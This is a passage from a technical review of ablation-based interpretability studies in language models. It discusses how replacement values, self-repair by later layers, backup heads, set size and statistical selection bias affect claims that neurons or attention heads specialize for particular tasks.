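| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 26.4 | 2.6 |

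As the set grows, the ratio falls but the difference rises. Li and Subramani's neuron gap is also a difference, but it fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they selected the top 30% of neurons for each question rather than the top 10%. Set size therefore matters in both studies, but its effect depends on the formula and on how damaged the model already is. Armstrong and colleagues report no clear specialization for subjects at any size they tried, from 0.5% to 20%, but they did not try sets as small as 0.1%.

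Averaging activity over all tokens can hide neurons that respond to a subject's technical terms. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 1.0 on technical terms in biology and 0.1 on every other token. If a tenth of the tokens in biology questions are technical terms, its average is 0.19 on biology and 0.10 on each of the other three subjects. Although it responds ten times as strongly to biology terms, its biology share is only 0.19 / 0.49, or 0.39, far below 0.60. A neuron that responds ten times as strongly to every Chinese token has a share of 0.77. Attribution can find the biology neuron if the neuron affects the answer, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient methods may find neurons that their method misses.

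The evidence is mixed on whether larger models have more specialized neurons. Li and Subramani found large neuron gaps even in models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Scale had no clear effect among the six models Han and colleagues tested, where the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain damage was 6.1 for the smallest model, 12.3 for one of the two 32-billion-parameter models and 8.5 for the largest. Armstrong and colleagues found that within-domain damage rose with size, but their three models came from different companies and had different training data.

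A subject such as biomedicine may not correspond to any single kind of processing, because it combines recall, calculation and reading. Han and colleagues group tasks by the kind of reasoning they require. Li and Subramani's sets are narrower still, because attribution finds whatever differs between the original and altered questions. For ARC and the color questions, the altered version has the same answer options in a different order, so the method favors neurons that help the model choose the right letter over neurons that contain knowledge of science. Their neuron circuits could be specific to a question format without providing any evidence about subjects.

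### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to repeat the study of academic subjects with both selection methods in the same models. The Qwen2.5 models are a natural choice because Armstrong and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and Han and colleagues used two larger ones.

Each question would need an altered version that keeps the format but requires different knowledge from the same subject. For example, "Which part of a cell produces energy?" could become "Which part of a cell assembles proteins?" The experimenter would select neurons by attribution and, separately, by activation share, and remove the same number with each method, testing both 0.1% and 2% of the model's neurons. After each removal, they would test every subject with new questions in at least two formats. They would measure log-probability because it can keep falling after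 accuracy reaches the level of guessing.

If the selection method explains the conflict, neurons chosen by attribution should give a clearly diagonal matrix for subjects even in the smallest model, while neurons chosen by activity should not. If scale explains it, both methods should give a more diagonal matrix in the larger models. If set size explains it, the matrix should be more diagonal at 0.1% than at 2%, whichever method chose the neurons. If subjects are the wrong kind of domain, regrouping the same questions by the reasoning they require should make the matrix more diagonal, and none of the other changes should help much.

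Testing the effect of component size needs a separate comparison that removes the same number of neurons each time. One MLP block of Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. An experimenter could remove the block with the highest attribution score for a task, then restore it and remove the 9,216 highest-scoring neurons from anywhere in the model. If the scattered neurons produced a larger specificity gap, the difference could not come from removing less of the model.

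## How the method of removal changes the result

Removing the same components and testing the same tasks can still give different selectivity scores, depending on what replaces the missing output. A zero, an average and a value taken from another input disturb later layers to different degrees. Those layers can also compensate for part of the loss, possibly more on one set of tasks than on the other.

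### What takes the output's place

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, split a head's output on an input x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, and δ(x) is the difference between its output on x and that average. Common ablation methods treat μ and δ(x) differently.

| Method | What later layers receive | What remains of the original output |
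|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | μ | The average |
| Resample | The output on a randomly chosen other input | The average, plus another input's deviation |
| Counterfactual | The output on an edited version of x | Whatever the two versions have in common |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Nothing specific to x |

Suppose a head produces almost the same output on every input. The output carries almost no information about the input, but later layers learned to work with that constant present. Mean ablation does almost no damage because it barely changes the head's output, while zero ablation removes the constant and can do a lot of damage.

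The names of removal methods are not always reliable. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" to mean making a head attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones. The head then outputs an average over the current text, so its output still depends on the input.

### Lost information and disruption

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that ablation does damage by deleting information the model would have used, and that it can do more by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. The value that replaces the component's output may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may form a combination with other components' outputs that never occurred in training.

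Their example is a classifier that relies on one component to tell its two possible inputs apart. Without the component's information, a reasonable prediction gives each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. Replacing the component's output with its output for the other input removes the same information, but the model then gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite.

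To keep disruption as small as possible, Li and Janson replace the output with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of KL(intact model's prediction, prediction with the output set to a)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant that replaces the component's output starts at that output's average, and gradient descent then adjusts it to reduce the damage. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Resampling, for example, uses many different values, and its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best single value.

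The comparison of methods covered all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object identification task. For the median component, the middle column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method.

| Method | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
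| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson attribute about 89% of the damage from zero-ablating the median component to disruption. The ablation method affects how components rank as well as the size of their measured effects, so the top five heads under zero ablation may not be the top five under another method.

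The removal method also affects how well a small part of the model seems to explain a task. Li and Janson searched for sets of 1,000 connections between components that could perform the same task with all other connections ablated. With optimal ablation, the best set's loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

Disruption cancels out of a selectivity score only if it hurts the target and control sets equally. Suppose zero ablation does 1.00 nats of damage on the target, 0.11 from lost information and 0.89 from disruption. On the control, lost information also does 0.11 nats of damage, but disruption does 10% less than on the target, so the total is 0.91. The component then has a selectivity of 0.09 nats, all of it due to the difference in disruption.

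Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. The constant contains no information about the individual input, but it can push the model toward the most common answer in the set, as the average may have done in Mazaheri's control. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant may also activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task. Their measure compares the ablated model with the intact one instead of with the correct answers, so it can never be negative. A head that interferes with a task therefore counts as important to it, even if removing the head improves accuracy.

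### One neuron, five replacement values

A neuron's mean activity depends on which inputs are averaged. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 5 on every target input and 0 on every control input. The table shows how far five replacement values move the neuron from its normal activity.

| Replacement | Change on target inputs | Change on control inputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 0 | 5 |
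| Mean of the control set | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean of both sets pooled, in equal numbers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Mean of the target set | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Each set's own mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If damage is proportional to the size of the change, the same neuron can look specialized for the target, specialized for the control or irrelevant to both.

General text usually contains little of the target domain, so a neuron's mean activation on it is close to the mean on the control set. If a neuron's activation is 5 on target inputs and 0 on all others, and 1% of the general text comes from the target domain, the mean is 0.05. Replacing the activation with this mean changes it by 4.95 on target inputs and 0.05 on control inputs. On target inputs, the replacement removes the neuron's signal and also inserts a value typical of ordinary text, so the target damage includes disruption that the control damage does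 not. A mean taken from target inputs has the opposite bias.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training text, replaces each head's output with its average on the source language rather than on the language under test. If a head only encodes which language the input is in, this replacement would signal the wrong language to later layers, and the measured damage would include their response to that error.

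Using each set's own mean avoids this mismatch, but it removes only the differences between one arithmetic problem and another, leaving in place any signal that the input is arithmetic. Optimal ablation has the same limitation if the experimenter fits a separate constant to each set. Fitting a single constant to both sets would remove that signal.

For the neuron in the example, zero is the normal resting value, so zero ablation is a reasonable way to simulate a neuron that never fires. It is less suitable for a neuron with an activity of 105 on the target set and 100 on the control set, because it would mostly measure the effect of removing a constant. Replacing that neuron's activity with the control mean would change it by 5 on the target and 0 on the control. Since no replacement is neutral for every component, it makes sense to compute selectivity with at least two, such as the pooled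 mean and the control mean. If the score changes sign between them, it depends too much on the replacement to support a claim about the component.

### Later components can compensate

Even a perfectly neutral replacement would not isolate a component's contribution, because later components change their output when it is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They measured the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. Compensation was strongest when they removed a middle layer, with later layers restoring about 70% of the drop in this score.

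Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behavior, called self-repair, when they removed single heads on ordinary text. They first computed each head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the correct token's logit, and then measured

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If replacing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, or 60% of the head's direct effect. The amount restored varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the later parts overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

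Some of this self-repair comes from backup heads that take over the removed head's function, and some comes from components that normally counteract that head. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the three heads that copy the correct name to the output in indirect-object identification. After those heads were removed, two heads that normally suppress copied names accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

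The rescaling step before the model's output also contributes. The model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the old logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct loss is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

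The size of this effect depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been contributing to it. Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

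Rescaling the logits can bias selectivity toward difficult tasks. Multiplying all the logits by 1.02 widens the gaps between them. This makes the correct answer more probable if it already had the highest logit, and less probable if another answer's logit was much higher. If removing a head rescales the logits in this way, it could improve performance on an easy control task and hurt performance on a difficult target task, even if the head has no role in either.

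### Unequal repair

Self-repair cancels out of a difference only if it restores the same amount on both sets. The table shows two invented cases, with contributions and damage in nats.

| Case | Set | Contribution in the intact model | Share restored | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden selectivity | Target | 0.50 | 70% | 0.15 |
| | Control | 0.15 | 0% | 0.15 |
| False selectivity | Target | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |
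| | Control | 0.50 | 70% | 0.15 |

In the hidden case, the head contributes more than three times as much to the target set as to the other set, but its selectivity is zero. In the false case, it contributes equally to both sets, but its selectivity is 0.35.

The rest of the network seems unlikely to compensate equally for every head that is removed, because compensation varies so much between prompts. Rushing and Nanda looked at which neurons in the last layer of Pythia-160M compensated most for the removal of one head. Even the most frequent neuron was in the top ten on only 16% of the tokens they examined. They also had the impression that the network compensates little or not at all for heads that attend to the previous token. If so, ranking heads by the damage their removal causes favors these heads over ones that contribute just as much in the intact model but have backups.

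An experimenter can check for unequal repair by computing a head's direct effect on both sets and comparing it with the change in the logit. This check is limited because the direct effect leaves out the information a head passes to later components, which may be the main way the head matters.

Whether to correct for repair by later layers depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to delete a capability needs the damage measured without the correction, because a capability that later layers restore is still there. The correction is useful for explaining the intact model, which requires knowing what the head did before its removal.

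### Backups that look harmless alone

Two heads can supply the same information, so that the model needs only one of them. The next table shows the damage in nats when such a pair serves the target task and when it serves only the control task.

| Heads removed | Backup on target: target damage | Backup on target: control damage | Backup on control: target damage | Backup on control: control damage |
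|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

When the backup is on the target, each head looks harmless alone, but together they have a selectivity of 0.78. The interaction between them is the part of the joint damage that the separate damages do not explain:

interaction = D(both) − D(first) − D(second) = 0.80 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.78

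Searches that add up separate effects, as Bair and colleagues' does, assume that this quantity is close to zero.

When the backup head compensates for the first head on the control task, removing only the first head gives a selectivity of 0.39, so that head seems specialized for the target. Removing both heads shows that the control task depends on the same information, and selectivity falls to 0.03. Low control damage from a single removal is therefore weaker evidence of specialization than it appears.

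Interactions can also be negative. If two heads perform successive steps of one calculation, removing either may do 0.80 nats of damage, and removing both may do no more. Adding the two figures would then count the same damage twice.

The Shapley value is one way to divide joint damage fairly, and Li and Janson note that it is compatible with any ablation method. It averages the extra damage from removing a component over every possible removal order. In the pair that serves the target, the first head adds 0.01 if removed first and 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 if removed second, for an average of 0.40. The second head also gets 0.40. For the control damages, each head's value is 0.01.

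Testing every pair of heads takes a lot of compute, since 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. It takes less compute to remove one head, record which later heads' direct effects grow, and then remove those too. This finds backup heads that respond to the first head's absence, but it can miss two heads that always supply the same information, because removing one may not change the other.

### Plotting selectivity against dose

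Selectivity can rise and then fall as more components are removed, even if every component is equally selective. Suppose the target and control tasks both start at 95.3% accuracy, or 3 logits on the logistic curve, and each removal lowers the target by 1 logit and the control by 0.5. The gap between their accuracies grows to about 50 percentage points after five removals, then shrinks to about 12 after ten.

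| Components removed | Target accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Difference between drops (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 73.1 | 46.2 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 50.0 | 45.3 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

An experimenter who removed only one component, or all twelve, would report little selectivity. Removing one does little harm to either task, and removing all twelve leaves performance on both near the floor. In a real experiment, components further down the list are also less selective, so the selectivity curve falls sooner.

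In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, covering 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the entries of the residual stream that responded most differently to the two kinds of sentence, then tested the model on new pairs with those entries removed. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points, with random units as the comparison rather than another task.

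| Units removed | Replacement | Selected units | Random units | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 | 5.5 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 | 4.5 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 | 1.2 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 | 1.4 |

With zero ablation, the difference between targeted and random removal is largest when 1% of units are removed. At 5%, random removal does almost as much harm as targeted removal, so researchers who tested only 5% could conclude that the selected units hardly matter more than others.

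Plotting control damage against target damage makes sets of components easier to compare, because the number removed no longer matters. The experimenter can compare how much removing each set harms the control task when target accuracy has fallen by, say, 20 points. A curve for randomly chosen components on the same plot shows how much selectivity comes from the tasks themselves.

### Which findings survive a change of method

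In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results, switching from zero to mean ablation hardly changed the damage from removing the selected units but more than tripled the damage from removing random ones. In five of the seven models, the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more, because average activity in those models was close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe replacing each removed unit's activity with a single average over all units in all layers. That value could be unusual for many individual units, which may be why random removal became so harmful.

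The results for the mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B depended much less on the ablation method. Switching from zero to mean ablation reduced the drop on GSM8K from 40.6 to 36.3 points and the drop on bare arithmetic from 60.2 to 55.4, while the drop on the control tasks stayed at 1.0. These differences are smaller than the variation between random samples of questions, so the low control damage is not specific to zero ablation. Li and Subramani also report that their conclusions about circuits hold under mean ablation.

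Changing the removal method can change the size of an effect without changing its sign or the ranking of components. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked highest for recalling facts whether the experimenters replaced its output with zeros, averages or outputs from other inputs. The difference between the effects of swapping outputs and deleting them also kept its sign, but its size depended on the deletion method. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, the selected heads still mattered under zero ablation, but tests that kept only those heads gave less consistent results.

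Roll and colleagues tested replacing weights instead of outputs. Setting the weights to the average of their whole matrix, rather than to zero, changed the typical shift in the model's predictions by about 2%, because that average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. Using each column's average changed the shift by about 55%.

Other contrasts disappear when the method of removal changes. Setting the residual stream to its average affected performance on Mazaheri's matched questions very differently, but setting it to zero greatly reduced performance on all of them. In Park and colleagues' pilot, mean ablation showed no contrast between five heads linked to reasoning and five that had been important before the model's reasoning training. Removing either set lowered the score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50.

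Park and colleagues chose zero ablation for their main experiments, partly because mean ablation did not separate the groups well. They also point out that a good reference average is hard to construct when prompts differ in length, content and stage of reasoning. But choosing a method because it separates the groups makes a separation more likely to appear, whether or not the heads are specialized. In the main experiment, zero ablation separated the groups on the same competition, but removing the reasoning heads did less damage, 7.2 points against 13.2. Fixing the replacement before seeing the results, and reporting a second one alongside it, would protect against this bias.

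## Chance, selection and random controls

Fixing the removal method in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever method gives a favorable result, but searching for components also selects for favorable results. Every measured selectivity contains random error, so a researcher who ranks a thousand components and reports the top one will tend to pick one whose error is large and positive.

### Noise in a difference

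The measured damage from an ablation varies slightly with the sample of questions. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by an amount that varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.35 nats. The average over 100 questions then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 0.35 / √100 = 0.035 nats.

Selectivity is the difference between two such averages. If they come from separate samples of questions, their errors are independent and the variances add:

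variance of (D_T − D_U) = variance of D_T + variance of D_U

D_T is the damage to the target set and D_U is the damage to the control set. If each has a standard error of 0.035 nats, their difference has a standard error of √(0.035² + 0.035²), or about 0.05 nats. Averaging several control tasks reduces the control's share of this error but not the target's.

Subtraction also removes some of the real variation between components. Suppose that 95% of the variance in each damage is real and 5% is noise, and that the two damages correlate at 0.85 because some components matter for everything. If the damages have equal variances, the real share of the variance in their difference is

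(0.95 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.67

A third of the variation in selectivity is then noise, although each measurement of damage is very precise. So a ranking by selectivity can change between samples of questions even when a ranking by damage is stable.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose a model has 1,000 components, none of them selective, and each selectivity score has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.05 nats. The highest score will on average be 3.2 standard errors above zero, or 0.16 nats. The top five will average 0.14 nats. Among a million neurons, the highest score would average 0.24 nats. Using four times as many questions would halve these scores.

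Measuring the winner again on new questions gives a new error, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so the score tends to fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the true selectivities are normally distributed around zero with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², then

expected true selectivity = measured selectivity × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The table applies this to the best of 1,000 components, with a standard error of 0.05 nats.

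| Standard deviation of true selectivities (τ) | Highest measured selectivity | Expected true selectivity of that component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The first two rows have almost the same top score, so a top score of 0.17 by itself provides little evidence about whether the model has any selective components.

A stricter significance threshold helps identify selective components, but it doesn't help measure how selective they are. At the usual 5% level, about 50 of the 1,000 unselective components would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to 3.9 standard errors, or 0.19 nats. A component with a true selectivity of 0.15 nats would pass only about 19% of the time, and whenever it passed, its score would be at least 0.04 nats too high.

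Sorting components into groups can make noise look like a pattern. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study of brain cells in which a manipulation has no effect on the population as a whole. The researchers then group the cells by their activity before the manipulation, which now appears to raise activity in the cells that started low. Some of those cells started low only by chance, so their activity would have risen anyway.

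The same mistake can produce a false double dissociation. An experimenter might select the five components with the highest arithmetic damage minus code damage, and the five with the lowest. If the true damage is zero for all 1,000 components on both tasks, the first five will still average about 0.07 nats of apparent damage on arithmetic and −0.07 on code, and the second five will show the reverse. On new questions, all four averages should be close to zero.

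### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis, or double dipping: using the same data to select something and then to test it. Brain imaging is prone to it because a scan measures around 100,000 small cubes of the brain, called voxels. For *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the papers and could not tell whether another 14% contained one. They did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, because the distortion may be small or affect only a side result.

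The distortion can also be large. In one demonstration, they used brain scans of people judging whether pictured objects were animate or, in another task, whether they were pleasant. They selected voxels using all the data, trained a simple classifier on half of it and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significantly above chance.

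A second demonstration, closer to a selectivity experiment, simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. It selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The true difference was zero, but the comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. Experimenters introduce the same bias if they select heads by how much ablating them damages arithmetic, then reuse the same arithmetic questions to compare arithmetic with code, because the selection inflates the measured damage to arithmetic but not to code.

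Selecting components by total damage and then testing the difference seems to avoid the problem, since the total favors neither task. It does so only under a condition that follows from

covariance of (D_T + D_U) and (D_T − D_U) = variance of D_T − variance of D_U

If the target's errors are larger than the control's, a high total is more likely to come from an upward error on the target than on the control, and the difference will be biased upward. Kriegeskorte and his coauthors also warn that a selection rule and a test can seem independent when they are not.

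### Held-out questions

The usual remedy is to select components on one set of questions, called the discovery set, and measure their selectivity on held-out questions. The chance errors that favored the selected components don't carry over to the held-out questions, so the new estimate is unbiased even if the selection was poor. It is also less precise, because splitting 200 questions into two halves makes each half's standard error about 1.4 times as large as the full set's. The experimenter must also use the discovery set to choose the number of heads to remove and any other tuned setting, since choosing the setting with the best held-out score would bring the bias back.

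The claim determines how different the new data must be. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, who had publicly disagreed on the subject, agreed that new data from the same people can support a claim about those people, but that a claim about people in general requires new people. By analogy, held-out questions can confirm that certain heads in one model are selective, but a claim about language models in general requires testing other models. If the held-out questions use the same template as the discovery questions, they also can't show whether the heads remain selective when questions are phrased differently.

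The five researchers agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size, but disagreed about whether papers should ever present them. One of them, Thomas Nichols, noted that the bias shrinks toward zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise. When a head lowers accuracy by 40 points, little of that drop is due to luck, but a selectivity of 0.1 nats may well be mostly luck.

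### Ablating the wrong thing

Held-out data cannot correct an ablation that removes the wrong thing. While checking an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small, Huang found that it did not remove single heads at all. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, and a final matrix converts these into a vector of 768 numbers for the residual stream. The attention block's output is, apart from a constant,

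output = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

where z₁ is the first head's 64 numbers and W₁ is its part of the matrix. Removing the first head means setting z₁ to zero before the multiplication. The program instead used a hook, a piece of code that changes a value while the model runs, to set 64 of the 768 final numbers to zero. This removed a twelfth of the entries of every head's contribution and left the other eleven twelfths of the intended head's contribution in place.

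Across all 144 heads, the damage from the faulty method correlated with the damage from the correct one at only 0.057. The two top-five lists had no heads in common. Two random lists of five would also share none about 84% of the time, so the faulty method did no better than chance at finding the important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again did not overlap.

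Deleting part of every head's output can do real damage that recurs on new questions, so the faulty scores could pass a held-out test. Huang's corrected program checks directly that the hook zeroes only the chosen head's 64 numbers before the multiplication, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

### Important heads that may not be selective

With the corrected method, Huang selected the five heads that did the most damage to copying on 100 discovery examples and tested them on 100 held-out ones. Four were in the first two layers and one in the last. Damage was consistent between the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.974 over all 144 heads.

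Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. The layer-matched draws excluded the selected heads, which would otherwise have entered their own control group. The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of draws and k is the number that score at least as high as the selected set. If none of 1,000 draws does, p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The table gives damage and selectivity in nats, with addition as the control task.

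| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy on addition | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Damage to copying, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Damage to copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Damage to copying, random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| p-value for damage | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Selectivity, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Selectivity, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
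| p-value for selectivity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the 2,000 random sets did as much damage to copying as the selected heads, but about 77 of the 1,000 sets drawn from the whole model were at least as selective. Huang had committed in advance to doing one larger run, with 500 examples per task, and reporting it whatever the result. In that run, the selected heads again did more damage than any random set, but their selectivity fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274, meaning that more than a quarter of the random sets were at least as selective.

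These p-values compare the selected heads' selectivity with that of other heads, not with zero. In the first run, the middle 90% of random sets had selectivities between −0.130 and 0.163 nats. Some of that spread is noise, but some reflects real differences between heads and would remain even with more questions. The selected heads may well have a selectivity above zero and still be no more selective than many random sets.

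The test has two other limitations. Huang compared the selected heads' selectivity only with that of heads drawn from the whole model, although most of the selected heads are in the first two layers, where heads may differ from the rest. Each set's score is also the average of five separate ablations, not the effect of removing all five heads together. The 1,000 draws therefore need almost no extra compute, because they reuse figures Huang had already computed, but the test misses heads that compensate for each other when only one is removed.

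### A control task the model cannot do

In DistilGPT2, the selected heads clearly beat random ones on selectivity as well. But the control task is again addition, which neither model can do. This limits what we can conclude, because although log-probability can still fall on addition, the fall doesn't measure the loss of an ability.

The sums in this task range from 2 to 40. A model that spread its probability evenly over these 39 answers, without doing any addition, would score −3.66 nats. GPT-2 small scores −7.44 and DistilGPT2 −7.38, both far worse. Their scores mostly reflect how much probability they give to particular numbers after an equals sign, regardless of the correct sum. Removing a head could raise the score just by making the model less confident in its wrong answers.

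Low control damage in DistilGPT2 shows that removing the copying heads doesn't disturb every prediction equally. It cannot show that the removal leaves arithmetic or any other ability intact, because the model can't do arithmetic in the first place. A better control would be a task these models do well, such as choosing the verb form that agrees with a subject. If the copying heads still had a selectivity near 0.49 nats against that task, the evidence for specialization would be much stronger.

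### A control that only adds noise

A control on which the model can only guess causes a related problem in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026). Kadir and Sonntag studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and text, and tested heads that attend strongly to the part of an image that a question is about. They ranked heads in 12 ways, varying the question type, the image dataset and the text position from which they measured attention. They then took the top 100 heads from each ranking, about 9% of the model's heads, and blocked them from attending to the image.

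The model then answered a four-option question about what an image showed. In the matched condition, the image showed the correct answer. In the mismatched condition, it showed something that was not among the options. Their necessity score is

necessity = drop on matched images − drop on mismatched images

where each drop is the fall in the probability of the correct answer. The subtraction should remove generic damage. But the intact model gave the correct answer a probability of 99.5% on matched images and only 21.7% on mismatched ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Generic damage could hardly lower the second figure, so the subtraction could not remove it.

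Blocking the heads changed the probability on individual mismatched images by 14 to 21 points on average in most settings, but the rises and falls cancelled out. Across the 12 rankings, the necessity score was therefore nearly equal to the matched drop alone, but the added noise made its confidence interval 1.5 to 7 times as wide as the matched drop's.

Kadir and Sonntag recognized this and used other controls for generic damage. They built five sets of heads that were likely to disrupt the model, including all the heads in three consecutive layers and 400 random heads. Blocking these sets' attention to the image gave necessity scores of at most 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the best ranking. They also replaced the mismatched condition with questions that the model could answer from the text alone. Blocking the selected heads' attention to the image had no measurable effect on these questions,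 which left a score of 0.112.

A third test used a grid of four photographs and hid one of them from the selected heads. Hiding the photograph that showed the answer lowered the probability of the correct answer by 33 points more than hiding one of the others did. The largest possible difference was about 72 points. This is a better contrast than the first because both conditions use the same question and the same kind of intervention, and accuracy can fall in both.

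These tests support a claim only about what the heads take from the image. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked the same 100 heads from attending to text, performance on the text-only questions fell by 64.5 points, compared with 41.5 points when they did the same to the 100 heads that attend most to text. Removing the heads entirely would probably hurt performance on both kinds of question.

### Why one random draw is not enough

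Many papers compare selected heads with a single random set. Xu first drew one random set per comparison and then drew ten, always from the same layers as the selected heads. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number means accuracy improved.

| Model and heads | Selected heads | Single random draw | Mean of ten draws | Standard deviation of ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
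| Pythia, successor | 38.1 | 3.4 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| OLMo, successor | 80.5 | 40.7 | 57.5 | 18.1 |
| OLMo, attends to the repeated name | 32 | −5 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| OLMoE, attends to the correct name | 18 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 |

Compared with a single random set of heads, Pythia's successor heads appeared to do 11 times as much damage. With ten random sets, the ratio was 1.8, and the effects of those sets ranged from a 1-point improvement to a 73-point drop. The damage from the successor heads was only about 0.6 standard deviations above the random average. In the last row, the single draw was close to the average, but Xu could not have known that without the other draws.

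Kadir and Sonntag found even wider variation when they steered heads instead of blocking them. They forced a set of heads to attend to one photograph in the grid, and measured how much more probable the correct answer was when the heads attended to the correct photograph than when they attended to a wrong one. Single random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84. The set with the highest necessity score reached 0.148 on steering, and its 20 random sets averaged 0.147. A researcher who compared it with only one random set could have reported it as far better or far worse than random. None of the 12 selected sets steered significantly better than random sets from the same layers.

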